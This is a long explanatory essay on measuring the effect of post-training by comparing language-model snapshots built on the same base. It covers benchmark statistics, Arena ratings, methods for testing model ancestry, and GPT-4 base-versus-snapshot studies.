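# What model revisions built on the same base show about post-training

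## Base models, post-training and how scores are compared

A large language model is trained in two broad phases. Pretraining produces a *base model*, a network that continues text. Post-training turns that network into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and writes code. AI companies often release several versions of a model that appear to share one base, such as the dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o or the two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. When two such versions score differently on the same test, the difference may measure the effect of the change in post-training. Outsiders have few other ways to measure this effect because the companies rarely publish their training methods in full.

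### How a model is made

Pretraining comes first and has usually taken most of the computing power. The developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens that came next more probable. The resulting base model produces fluent text and encodes a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, because both follow questions on the web.

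Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the larger, 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on another 100 billion that included many long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs.

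*Mid-training* is extra training on selected data between pretraining and post-training. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025), and it still lacked a standard definition when *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposed one. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of mid-training as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics or coding, while preserving general competence.

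Authors disagree about whether mid-training is part of making the base or part of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of making the base. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, uses "post-training" for everything after most of pretraining, including mid-training. If a company gave an old pretraining run a new round of mid-training, the result would therefore be a new base under the first definition and a post-training update under the second. The data overlap too. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in its mid-training mix, so the Olmo 3 base has already been trained on some post-training material.

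Post-training usually combines three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the network to reproduce good answers to a collection of prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better kind more probable relative to the worse. Some developers first train a separate reward model on such pairs and use it to grade new answers; the Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimisation, which does not need a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. This method suits mathematics and code well because a program can check a final answer or run tests.

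Ettinger and colleagues applied the three methods in that order to make Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and saw gains at each stage. They also used the same base to make Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct replies, and a group of models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base.

### Snapshots and revisions

A *snapshot* is one fixed release of a model, usually with a date in its name. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* documentation lists three, from May, August and November 2024, and developers can select one to keep a product's behaviour consistent. Anthropic stopped putting dates in model names with its Claude 4.6 generation, but according to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each name still refers to one set of weights, and any update gets a new name. But Anthropic warns that changes to the software around the weights, such as request routing,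 safety classifiers and sampling code, occasionally alter behaviour slightly.

Some model names refer to different models over time. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the latest model that ChatGPT offers its paying users, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists another change to the underlying model on 24 November 2026. A score reported under such a name is hard to interpret without the test date.

Companies revise models this way because pretraining is slow and expensive. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about 9 days. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training used about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with roughly 43,000 for the base.

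Commercial laboratories have followed a similar pattern. An Interconnects essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 (a nickname for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Claude 3.7 came in post-training, while the company was still working on stronger bases. The essay compares this to Formula 1, where most teams begin the year with a new chassis and engine and then spend the season improving aerodynamics. It also reports that OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from an average of 35 to 48 on a set of post-training tests between its first and second versions, with the majority of its pretraining unchanged. That wording allows for some new mid-training, so post-training in the narrow sense may not account for all 13 points.

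### The same-base comparison

A model's score on a test depends on its base, its post-training and the conditions of the test. Write the score as S(B, P, T). Take two snapshots with the same base B, under the same test conditions T, but with different post-training, P₁ and P₂. Then the difference

S(B, P₂, T) − S(B, P₁, T)

is the effect of replacing the first post-training recipe with the second. This is a *same-base comparison*. The reasoning is that of any controlled experiment, and it fails if B or T changed along with P.

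With closed models, outsiders usually have to infer that two releases share a base, sometimes on thin evidence. Even when the base is certain, differences in test conditions can make scores hard to compare. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a collection of testing programs with a table of results, lists o3-mini at 67.6% on the science test GPQA at its low reasoning setting and 77.2% at its high setting, a gap of almost ten points for the same model. In the same table's column for the mathematics test MATH, models from o1 onwards were tested on a newer 500-question version, so their scores are not exactly comparable with those of older models. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and, in tests where a model has to carry out a task, on the *scaffold*, the program that gives the model tools and lets it act in repeated steps.

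A clean comparison of two snapshots built on the same base measures only the difference between their post-training recipes. Suppose the base scores 20% on a test, the first snapshot 50% and the second 55%. The second recipe beat the first by 5 points, but post-training as a whole added 35 points to the second snapshot, which only a test of the raw base can show. A small difference between snapshots can therefore coexist with a very large effect of post-training. If the newer snapshot scores lower than the older one, its recipe did worse on that test, but both snapshots may still be far above the base.

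Testers can rarely give a base model and a finished assistant quite the same test. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so testers tend to include several solved examples in the prompt, a practice OpenAI describes as a carry-over from evaluating base models. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base scores 43.8 on MATH and Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2, but the scores come from different test suites, one for base models and one for finished assistants. Post-training probably accounts for most of the 52-point difference, but we can't determine the exact share from these two scores.

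The estimate also applies to only one base. A recipe that adds five points to one network might add two or ten to another, and Interconnects argues that bigger bases can absorb more diverse changes than smaller ones. P combines the effects of everything in a new recipe, which may include better data, a different algorithm, more computing time, or copies of the test questions (*contamination*). Leaked questions raise the score through post-training, so the subtraction is still correct, but the gain won't carry over to questions the model has not seen.

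### The benchmarks

Nine tests recur in the published results for these models:

- MMLU: four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question and more need for reasoning.
- GPQA: 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at graduate level.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them in the full test set.
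- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming tasks, with automatic tests to grade the code.
- SimpleQA: short factual questions that have one correct answer and no options to choose from.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which the model must resolve by editing the project's code.
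- TAU-bench: simulated customer-service conversations, in which the model must use tools and keep to a company's rules.

Published results often cover only the hardest part of GPQA, a subset called GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts answer 65% of the full set correctly in their own fields. Skilled people from outside those fields reach 34%, even with half an hour or more of web access, compared with 25% for guessing. Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

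By 2025 the top scores on some of these tests were close to 100%. In OpenAI's table, o4-mini at its high setting scores 99.3% on HumanEval, and o3 scores about 98% on the 500-question MATH. At that level, two models with quite different abilities could get the same score.

### The Arena score

Benchmarks of this kind have a fixed standard of correctness, whereas Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

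Arena fits its scores to these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, because a plain win rate would overrate any model that happened to face weak opponents (Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The method gives each competitor a single number for strength, choosing the set of numbers that makes the actual votes most probable. It assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, the ratings predict that A beats C, even if no visitor ever compared A with C.

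Arena started in 2023 with the related Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If model A's score is d points above model B's, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 30 points, 10^(−30/400) is 0.84, so the higher-rated model's probability of winning is 1/1.84, or about 54%. A gap of 75 points gives 1/1.65, about 61%, and a gap of 144 points gives 1/1.44, about 70%. Equal scores give 50%, and a 400-point gap gives odds of ten to one. These percentages count a tie as half a win and half a loss, as does *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that started the site.

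Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every prediction the same. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a competitor's strength does not change over time, so in December 2023 LMSYS stopped pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4 and rated each version separately. Without separate ratings, Arena could not be used to compare models built on the same base.

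Visitors' votes depend on presentation as well as content. Arena can adjust its scores for answer length and formatting with *style control*, a method Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

### Sampling error

The questions in a test are a sample of those its makers might have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

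SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 50% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.25/198) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about 43% to 57%. At the same score on the 5,000 questions of MATH, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

The difference between two snapshots' scores includes the error in both. If both score near 50% on GPQA Diamond, each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 3.6²), or about 5 points. The gap must be nearly 10 points to pass the usual 95% threshold.

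Miller recommends comparing models question by question instead. Two models tend to fail on many of the same questions, and subtracting their scores on each question cancels out this shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between their question scores, the standard error of the difference falls from 5 points back to 3.6. Snapshots of one base plausibly agree more than unrelated models do, so the method should reduce the error more for them. But it requires the result for each question, and companies usually publish only totals.

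Repeated attempts at each question also make scores more precise, because models generate their answers with some randomness. In one of Miller's worked examples, making four attempts instead of one halved the variance. Further repeats help less and less, since they can't remove the error that comes from having so few questions. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

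Arena scores also have sampling error because they are estimated from a limited number of votes. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and most collect more. A thousand votes estimate a preference rate near 50% to within about 3 percentage points either way, or roughly 22 points of Arena score. Margins are smaller for popular models. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the interval for the top model is 6.5 points to each side.

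To test the noise in the scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025 without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Their intervals, about 20 points to each side, overlapped, as expected for identical models. A company that enters several variants in private and publishes only the best result biases its score upward, because the expected maximum of several noisy scores is higher than the expected value of one.

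## How to tell whether two releases share a base

More questions and more votes reduce sampling error, but they cannot rescue a comparison between two snapshots that have different bases. Outsiders can draw on four kinds of evidence about a shared base, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Published weights with a training report. The report names the base, and anyone can check the claim against the weights.
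2. A developer's explicit statement. The developer knows the answer, but outsiders have to take its word, and the wording is often loose.
3. Output signatures and behaviour, which outsiders can measure through an API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a model. Some results are strong evidence of a shared base, and others are almost worthless.
4. Circumstantial signs: an unchanged name, price, speed, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) or knowledge cutoff (the date at which the training data ends).

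Even good documentation can be wrong. While developing a test of model ancestry for *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an error in the records of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, an open model that researchers often use to study training. Its developers had documented it as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but the test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that they had used the version with duplicates.

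### Comparing published weights

Before training starts, a developer sets a network's weights to random numbers. A fine-tuned model keeps traces of its base's random start, while a model trained from scratch has its own random start. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this difference.

Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary: anyone can rearrange them, along with their connections, without changing the output. Ordinary training does not rearrange them. Unit 500 in a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 500 in its base, whereas in an unrelated model the closest match to unit 500 could be anywhere in the layer. The test has four steps:

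1. Take the same layer from both models and measure the similarity between every unit in one and every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. It should be close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for independent ones.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability of getting one at least that high from independent models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

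Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. It correctly classified all 210 pairs of these models, 69 of which were related. For Llama 2 and its descendant Code Llama, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. When Llama 2 was paired with each of four unrelated models, the p-values were not significant, ranging from 0.16 to 0.88. The team also trained two networks on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not flag them as related.

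The same method showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B. It detected no shared ancestry between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, Meta's later model of the same size (p = 0.57).

A second version of the test works even when units have been rearranged or the architectures differ. The team used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into Llama 3.2-3B, a smaller model that Meta made by pruning the larger one, or removing parts of its network. This version lacks the mathematical guarantee of the first, but its results on 141 independent model pairs looked like those of a valid test.

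A positive result shows that two releases have a common ancestor, but not that their post-training started from the same base. Llemma, a mathematics model, still tested as a relative of Llama 2 after training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Attributing Llemma's lead over Llama 2 to post-training would count all that extra text as post-training. DeepSeek-V3.1 raises the same problem because DeepSeek continued V3's pretraining to make it. Comparing weights can rule out a false claim of shared ancestry, but only a training report can show what happened between the ancestor and the release.

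This test does not detect distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the student started from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent, which is right for a same-base comparison because the student has a new base, however much it resembles its teacher.

### The output signature of a closed model

Companies that keep their weights secret have sometimes let API users see the probabilities of individual tokens. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed how to extract a signature of the network's last layer from these probabilities.

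To predict a token, the network first condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h. It then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

ℓ = Wh

The entries of ℓ are the *logits*, raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For a model like OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, v is about 100,000 and d is probably 4,096. Whatever the prompt, Wh is a combination of the same d columns of W, so the logits fill only a d-dimensional part of a v-dimensional space. If d were 2 and v were 3, every output would lie on the same flat plane in three-dimensional space. The angle of that plane depends on W and serves as the model's signature.

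To find the signature, a tester collects outputs for different prompts until new outputs stop adding dimensions, at which point the number of dimensions is d. The tester can then check whether an output from another snapshot lies in the same subspace. Most APIs return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so Finlayson and colleagues recovered the rest in batches using logit bias, a setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens. They estimated the cost for GPT-3.5 Turbo at under $1,000.

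The first two columns below follow their guide to interpreting changes between two measurements. The third adds the consequence for a same-base comparison.

| Change observed | Likely cause | Evidence about the base |
|---|---|---|
| Neither logits nor signature | No update | Same model |
| Logits only | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone | Strong evidence of a shared base |
| Logits, and a low-rank change in the signature | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights | Evidence of a shared base |
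| Logits, and the whole signature | Full fine-tuning | Almost none, since a new base would look the same |

A full fine-tune adjusts every parameter, including those in W, and even a slight adjustment to W tilts the plane. Finlayson and colleagues showed this with saved versions from a single training run of Pythia-70m. An output from the version at step 120,000 matched only that version's signature, and not those of the versions saved immediately before and after it. Since these versions differ only by a little more training, a changed signature does not prove that a company has switched to a new base. Most substantial post-training would probably change the signature too.

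Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the network's width, d, so a different d points to a new base or a pruned one. A matching d is only weak evidence of a shared base, because developers favour a few standard widths.

The method also depends on what the API allows. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, and OpenAI appeared to restrict access to probabilities after another team published a similar technique. A tester needs outputs from both snapshots and has to collect those from the older one before the company retires it.

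### Comparing behaviour

A tester can instead compare what two models predict. The most recent method of this kind, *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026), gave models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest near its final layer. It scored each pair of lists by the number of tokens in both, divided by the number in either, so two lists of 20 with 13 in common score 13/27, or 0.48. It also calculated a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap between answers to different prompts.

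The average scores for pairs among 32 open models were:

| Relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Model and the base it was fine-tuned from | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes within one model family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

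The models in the top row share no weights. Training data evidently shapes these predictions at least as much as inherited weights do, although the top two rows contain only three pairs each. Model revisions are hard to identify this way because the value for a fine-tuned model and its base (0.39) is close to the value for two successive generations from one developer (0.37). Developers tend to reuse data, so a new base can behave much like the old one.

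A very high score is better evidence of a shared base. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81, the highest in the pool. The three fine-tuned models in the table had drifted further from their bases because they were R1 distillations, meaning Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the method could pick out the true base of five R1 distillations from 33 candidates. The true base ranked first once and second four times. For two of those four models, the instruction-tuned version of the same base ranked first. For another, it was an R1 distillation of a different base, and for the smallest, it was a model from the next Qwen generation. In the one success, the method correctly chose a mathematics-specialised Qwen base, where a guess from the tokenizer and model size would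 have been wrong. They recommend using the method to narrow down candidates and warn against treating a score as proof on its own.

Other behavioural measures have produced plain errors. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than two unrelated models' predictions differed from each other. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.80 between Pythia-1.4b and a separately trained sibling, but only 0.77 between Pythia-1.4b and one of its own fine-tuned descendants. They also cite an earlier study in which versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B, which were independent models, resembled each other more than version 0.1 resembled any of its fine-tunes. An outsider relying on behaviour would have taken the two versions for snapshots of one base.

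Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a much more reliable test that needs only the model's outputs. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a model assigns higher probability to a developer's training documents the later they came in that developer's shuffled order, it must derive from that training run. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six.

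But the tester has to know the order of the training data, which companies rarely publish. One proposal is for a company to reveal the order of a small part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, which would let outsiders check a claim of shared ancestry without seeing the weights. Like the comparison of weights, though, this test can still give a positive result after a long period of extra pretraining.

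### Names, prices and other weak signs

A model's name is weak evidence of its base, as Mistral-7B shows. Price and speed are no better, because a company can change both without changing the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and an optional fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. A jump in speed, like that of the November 2024 GPT-4o snapshot, may still suggest a smaller network, but better hardware or software could also explain it.

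An unchanged tokenizer is equally weak evidence of a shared base, since developers keep tokenizers across generations. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, for example, have the same core vocabulary. A new tokenizer is a stronger sign of a new base, because a network learns its parameters for one vocabulary and switching would take substantial retraining.

A later knowledge cutoff shows that the developer added newer text, either by mid-training the old base or by pretraining a new one. An unchanged cutoff doesn't establish a shared base, because two separate pretraining runs could use the same data. A shared base is more plausible if the name, price, speed, tokenizer and cutoff all stay the same, but without other evidence, a comparison that assumes one is still based on a guess.

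### What is known about GPT-5 and recent Claude models

Anthropic has said that some of its 2026 releases share an underlying model. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the pair in June as one underlying model with different safeguards, and the company described the 5.2 pair the same way in November. For the 5.1 pair, the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes Anthropic's system card as describing two configurations "sharing identical model weights".

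Each of these statements concerns two products that Anthropic released together, so they do not establish that versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 share a base. In the November announcement, Anthropic says it "upgraded" Fable and Mythos, which could mean new post-training, extra mid-training or a new base. By contrast, Dario Amodei attributed most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. The improvement may well be real, but attributing it to post-training would require separate evidence that the two models share a base.

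The best-known account of GPT-5's origins is an outsider's inference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably applied much more post-training to a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining with $2 million of the old kind. Epoch AI also argues that competition left OpenAI little time to develop the new methods on a larger model.

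If Epoch AI is right, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have different bases. The gap between their scores would then understate the effect of GPT-5's post-training, which also had to make up for a weaker base. But the argument relies on estimates of cost and compute, and it does not identify GPT-5's base. It therefore gives no reason to treat GPT-5 as a revision of GPT-4o or to assume that later GPT-5 releases kept the same base. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of an earlier comparison of GPT-4 versions because of similar doubts.

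### What else can change between snapshots

Even when two snapshots share a base, other changes can distort the estimate. The table gives the usual direction of the error when the change affects the newer snapshot. The direction reverses if the change affects the older one.

| Change in the newer snapshot | Effect on the estimated gain from post-training |
|---|---|
| Extra pretraining or mid-training | Usually too high, but can be too low for skills that the new data neglects |
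| Distillation from a stronger model | Too high as a measure of what the recipe could do without that teacher |
| Pruning or quantisation | Usually too low, because compression tends to cost accuracy |
| New system prompt | Either way |
| Larger token budget | Usually too high |
| Better scaffold | Too high |
| Stricter safeguards | Too low |

Distillation, in which a company trains a snapshot on answers from a stronger model, is post-training, so the subtraction correctly includes its effect. But part of the gain came from the stronger model's pretraining, so another developer could not expect the same result from the recipe alone. Distillation can also distort the results of behavioural tests by making the student respond more like its teacher. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, the larger model they treated as the teacher, on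 69% of prompts. The R1 distillation of that Llama model did so on 79%.

Quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, is hard for outsiders to notice. On the TokenPrint measure, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.92 against its own 8-bit version and 0.85 against its 4-bit version. Both scores are higher than for any two different models in the pool. A company could therefore compress a model between snapshots without much visible change in its most likely tokens, though it might still do worse on harder tasks.

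A system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before the user's text, can raise or lower a score without any training. The token budget needs more care because post-training may have taught the newer snapshot to reason at greater length. If it did, the extra tokens are part of the effect of post-training, and a tester who cut them off would underestimate that effect. If the tester just allowed the newer snapshot more tokens, the resulting gain comes from the test conditions. The gap of almost ten points between o3-mini's low and high settings shows how large such an effect can be.

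### The same model with different safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are a limiting case for same-base comparisons because they also share their post-training, so their underlying models are identical. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is offered to approved organisations in those fields. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement with version 5, it said that Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer some queries sent to Fable. Any systematic gap between the two products' scores therefore comes from the conditions under which the model runs.

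Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to a table that paddo reproduces from Anthropic's launch page. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

Without that footnote, the gap would be hard to interpret. The blogger puts the standard error at about two points for each model, which makes it 2.8 points for the difference if the errors are independent. The 5.1-point gap is therefore just below the usual 95% threshold of about 5.5. The main evidence for a real effect is Anthropic's knowledge of where the safeguards activated.

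Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but an outsider who hadn't read the footnote could easily have attributed Mythos's five-point lead to better post-training. Comparisons across versions have the same problem. Fable 5 scored 42.0% in the same table, 13.8 points below Fable 5.1, and some of that difference may reflect changes in how often the safeguards intervened. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than a third as large as that difference.

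## GPT-4 from raw base to dated snapshots

Outsiders can usually compare only finished releases, because companies rarely let anyone test the base model. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is an exception because OpenAI gave a few outside researchers access to its base model, gpt-4-base. In March 2024, METR published a comparison of gpt-4-base with two snapshots made from it. The study therefore estimates what post-training as a whole added to a commercial model.

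### METR's test of the raw base

METR wanted to know how much safety margin an evaluation of dangerous abilities needs. A model that narrowly fails a test might pass it after more post-training by its developer, or by someone who has stolen the weights. To estimate the size of such improvements, METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task step by step.

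The suite had 195 tasks in 12 families, which fall into four categories:

| Category | Families | Tasks | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | 4 | 151 | 61% | GPQA Diamond questions, rough numerical estimates |
| Coding and computer systems | 6 | 41 | 36% | Repairing a faulty server, building a small web service |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | 2% | Very easy hacking exercises |
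| AI research | 1 | 1 | 1% | Fine-tuning an image classifier |

METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, which tripled the weight of those families in the average.

METR ran gpt-4-base, the March 2023 snapshot (gpt-4-0314) and the June 2023 snapshot (gpt-4-0613) in the same basic scaffold. The scaffold starts with a short prompt that describes the agent's situation and the format for actions. It then looks for a Bash or Python command in the model's text, runs it, and shows the model the output before the next action. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by that limit. METR also gave gpt-4-base a few-shot example of how an agent behaves.

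The base succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June snapshot on 30% (±6 points). These margins are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks. METR reports a gain of 26 points rather than 25, presumably because it subtracted unrounded scores. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gain is about 6 points, so chance cannot explain the gain.

METR compares the gain from GPT-4's post-training with the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold. The two gains are about the same size. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in its post-training as well as its base model, so this does not compare post-training with pretraining.

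METR then tried to improve the June snapshot's results without OpenAI's help. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and vision. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model picked one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so the margin on the difference is about 8.5 points if the errors are independent, slightly more than the 8-point gain.

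Scaffolds could also lower the score. METR ran two open-source alternatives, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. METR tentatively concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before evaluating it, and that large further gains are hard to get after that. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API and did not have the weights.

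The 26-point gap is probably an overestimate. METR notes that it spent only a day or two on prompting the base, and that better prompts would probably have raised the base's score. It adds that such prompting would count as work to bring out the model's abilities. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much effort the tester puts into the base, and no amount of effort is obviously the right one.

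The other reason is that METR picked tasks at a difficulty it expected to be informative about current agents. For some task families, it first ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, and kept the family only if that agent succeeded at least once. This removed tasks that were too hard for every agent and would have pulled the scores closer together. If METR had added impossible tasks with the same total weight as the existing ones, the gain would have halved, from 26 points to 13. In its guide to evaluating autonomous abilities, METR repeats the warning that the difficulty may suit the best GPT-4 agents too closely.

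Impossible tasks would also have halved the measured gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they affect the comparison between the two gains less than they affect either figure. But METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have scored higher if METR had put as much work into it. In that case, the gap between generations was smaller than METR measured, and the gain from post-training was larger relative to it.

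### The exam comparison

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with a post-trained GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, from the LSAT law school test to a sommelier's certificate. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's abilities on exams came mainly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, had not significantly changed them.

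The two averages hide sizeable differences on single exams, as a selection shows:

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
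| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |

The post-trained model did better on 13 of the 28 exams and worse on 15. Many of these exams are short, so much of the variation could be noise. The gain in chemistry and the loss in microeconomics each equal eight questions on a 60-question exam. The changes also follow no clear pattern by subject, since the model improved on the GRE's mathematics section but got worse at calculus.

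The base model was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, meaning that its confidence generally matched its accuracy. For example, answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI found that post-training made calibration significantly worse. Exam scores can stay the same when this happens, because they depend only on which option the model chooses. If training raised the probability of the model's preferred option from 60% to 95% on every question, the model would choose the same answers and get the same score, but its confidence would no longer match its accuracy.

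By contrast, GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs true statements with tempting falsehoods such as popular sayings, improved greatly after RLHF. The base model had scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5. However, OpenAI had not checked the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions, so it could not rule out contamination.

### Why the two results are compatible

OpenAI's exam method suited a base model well because the model could answer by continuing a document, which requires no post-training. The prompt was laid out like an answer key, with several solved problems, each followed by an explanation and a final line naming the correct letter. The new question came next in the same layout.

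OpenAI left the exams' free-response questions out of the comparison because, it said, its method of collecting those answers probably gave a model that could follow instructions an unfair advantage over the base model. METR's tasks required much more instruction-following, since an agent has to produce a valid command, interpret the result, choose a sensible next step and eventually submit an answer in the right form.

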